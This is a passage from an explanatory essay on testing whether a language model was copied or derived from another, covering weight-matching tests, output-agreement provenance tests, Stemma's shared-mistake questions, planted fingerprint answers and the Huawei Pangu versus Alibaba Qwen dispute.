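*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests whether one model comes from another by matching their hidden units, the calculating elements in each layer. Each unit in one model is paired with the most similar unit in the other. If one model comes from the other, unit 1 should match unit 1, unit 2 unit 2, and so on. If the models are unrelated, the matches should be in random order. Ten units can be in about 3.6 million different orders, so the chance of matching all ten correctly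 at random is about 1 in 3.6 million. A real layer has thousands of units, which makes a full match by chance far less likely still.

Among the 210 possible pairs of 21 models, the test correctly identified all 69 related pairs. It still worked on Llemma, whose developers had trained Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as in its original training. It also confirmed that Miqu, the model leaked by a Mistral customer's employee, came from Llama 2.

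Rearranging the units or changing the model's structure can defeat this version of the test. Zhu and colleagues therefore made another version that lines up the units before comparing them. It gave a clear result for every related pair of models they tried, even after they retrained entire layers from scratch.

Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, compared their weight test with four others that need access to the model's internals. They used LeaFBench, another group's collection of related and unrelated models. When each test wrongly flagged 1 percent of unrelated pairs, the four older tests caught 37 to 99 percent of related pairs, and the new one caught them all. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that some deliberate disguises might still evade their test.

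Distillation is harder to detect from weights. A developer distills a model by training a new one on its answers, so the new model doesn't have to contain any of the old weights. Zhu and colleagues count such a pair as independent, so their test would not help enforce Llama 4's rule that a model trained on its output must have a name beginning with "Llama".

### Comparing answers

When a company offers a model only as a service, outsiders can't download the weights, but they can send it prompts. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give the product and its suspected parent the same short, random prompts and count how often both predict the same next token. They avoid prompts such as "To be or not to", since nearly every model would continue with "be". They then count how often the product agrees with each of several unrelated models, called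 controls. To be identified as the parent, the suspected model has to agree with the product significantly more often than every control does.

Suppose a developer gives a suspicious product 1,000 prompts, and the most similar control matches it on 20 percent of them. If the developer's model were also unrelated and matched at the same rate, we would expect 200 matches, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 13. If the developer accepts a 1 percent chance of a false positive, the threshold is about 2.3 standard deviations above 200, or roughly 230 matches. A result of 260 matches would be well above the threshold. An unrelated model with a 20 percent rate would match that often only a few times in a million.

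This calculation is reliable only if the 20 percent baseline is right. If both companies make medical chatbots, and unrelated medical models typically agree on 26 percent of the prompts, then 260 matches would be ordinary. The controls matter a lot. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four, chosen at random, on a varied set of small models, fewer than one in ten of the test's positive results were correct.

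With a full set of controls, 3,000 prompts, and a false-positive threshold of 5 percent, the test found 80 to 90 percent of the derived models in two collections totaling more than 600 models, and 90 to 95 percent of its accusations were correct. Using more prompts uncovered more derived models but also led to more wrong accusations, because the test began to pick up real similarities between models that had no common origin. The threshold limits errors due to chance, but not errors caused by these similarities.

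Products also tend to add their own instructions to a model, which can change how it words its answers. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) therefore uses multiple-choice questions. It selects 40 that the original model answers confidently but wrongly, with a wrong answer that an unrelated model seldom gives. As with the misread bamboo characters, shared mistakes suggest a common source.

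In one example, a fine-tuned version of a Qwen model gave the same answer as the original on 32 of 40 random questions, and a separately trained Qwen model did so on 21. On the selected questions, the fine-tuned version matched the original on 39 and the separately trained model on 10.

Across 770 model pairs, 98 of them related, Stemma identified 87.8 percent of the related pairs while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the others. The best older test identified 19.4 percent. Much of this gap arose because many suspect models received their questions in a chat format that the original didn't use. When all the models received plain text, the best older test identified 81.6 percent and Stemma 89.8 percent. Stemma also remained effective when the researchers gave the models new instructions, roles to play or documents to consult.

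The related models included fine-tuned, merged, compressed and distilled versions. The 87.8 percent figure covers all of them, so it is not the detection rate for distillation alone. The researchers assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test.

Even a 1 percent false-positive rate can be too high for a developer that checks many products. If it tests 500 products and ten contain its model, it would flag about nine of the ten but also about five others, so more than a third of its accusations would be wrong. Zhang and colleagues advise against using Stemma as the only basis for enforcement.

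### Planting a secret response

Before releasing a model, a developer can also prepare to detect copies, for example by training the model to answer a nonsense question about lighthouses with "copper heron 4417". If someone else's product gave the same answer, it would be unlikely to be a coincidence. MiniCPM's unpublished bamboo characters provided similar evidence, though they weren't included for that purpose.

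The developer has to add hidden marks before anyone downloads the model, so they can't protect a version that is already public. Adding them takes extra training, which may make the model slightly worse. Nikolić and colleagues say that hidden marks have limited robustness to ordinary customization, and *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) argues that they are hard to preserve through long further training. Both groups were promoting alternatives, so they had some reason to emphasize the weaknesses.

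Merging two models could also weaken a planted response. A distilled model might never learn it, since the developer's secret question probably wouldn't be among those used to train it. If a product gives the secret answer, that is therefore strong evidence of copying, but a product that doesn't may still contain the model. Using a planted response as public evidence reveals it, so a developer would want to plant several.

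### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

On June 30, 2025, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter model. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted the paper in which Yoon and colleagues claimed that Huawei had made Pangu by expanding Alibaba's smaller Qwen 2.5 14B and training it further.

The group's test measures how widely the weights vary in each layer's attention matrices, which help the model relate words to one another. This gives a series of numbers from the first layer to the last. The group then calculated the correlation between two models' series, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall in perfect proportion. Pangu and Qwen scored 0.927 on average, while most pairs in a comparison of 12 models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. According to zhangxinyue (2025), the group also pointed to a line in Huawei's code that credited the copyright to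 the Qwen team.

Huawei denied on July 5 that it had based Pangu on "incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reported that Huawei acknowledged referring to other developers' open-source code. This could explain the copyright line, since a company can use Qwen's code with its own weights, but not the correlation.

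The people behind HonestAGI, which made the accusation, were hard to identify, and someone later deleted their analysis from GitHub, The Decoder reported. But both models were public, so other researchers could repeat the calculation without trusting HonestAGI. It was harder to determine how often unrelated models would get such a high score.

Later tests of HonestAGI's measure had mixed results. Zhang and Goldstein found that it caught 99.2 percent of related pairs on LeaFBench at a 1 percent false-positive rate. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, also found that models derived from the same base scored high. But some independently trained models scored high too, and their scores overlapped around 0.92 with those of different-sized models from the same series. Chen and colleagues rescaled their scores, so their 0.92 may not be equivalent to HonestAGI's 0.927.

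Other measures can also mislead. *FNF* (2026) reports that CKA, a common one, gave high similarity scores to clearly unrelated models. Replying to critics in *LLM Fingerprint*, HonestAGI conceded that one or two similarities could be coincidental but argued that Pangu had too many for that, including some in parts of the model other than attention. This argument is reasonable, though several similarities are weaker evidence if they all result from the same design choices.

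HonestAGI's evidence justified asking Huawei for an explanation but did not prove copying. Huawei could have answered better by publishing its training logs and weights saved early in training.

Proof of copying wouldn't necessarily have shown a serious breach of contract, either, because most Qwen models have a permissive Apache license. Huawei's claim to have developed Pangu independently would have been the bigger problem.

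### From a match to a breach

Suppose Meta tests a security company's public chatbot and finds that it runs on Llama 4. The company can legally do this if it gives credit and follows the license's other terms. If the company also secretly uses Llama for illegal surveillance, the chatbot's answers won't reveal it. To find out, Meta would need a witness, documents or access to the private system.

Some users' models cannot be tested from outside. If a military laboratory runs Llama on an isolated network, for example, Meta can neither compare the weights with its own nor query the model.

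These tests also don't identify the person who leaked a model. The match between Miqu and Llama 2 showed what Miqu was built from but not which customer's employee had posted it, just as the genetic match between HIV samples couldn't show whether anyone had taken the French virus deliberately. A secret response planted in a public release is the same in every copy, so it can't identify one recipient the way GISAID's marked data did.
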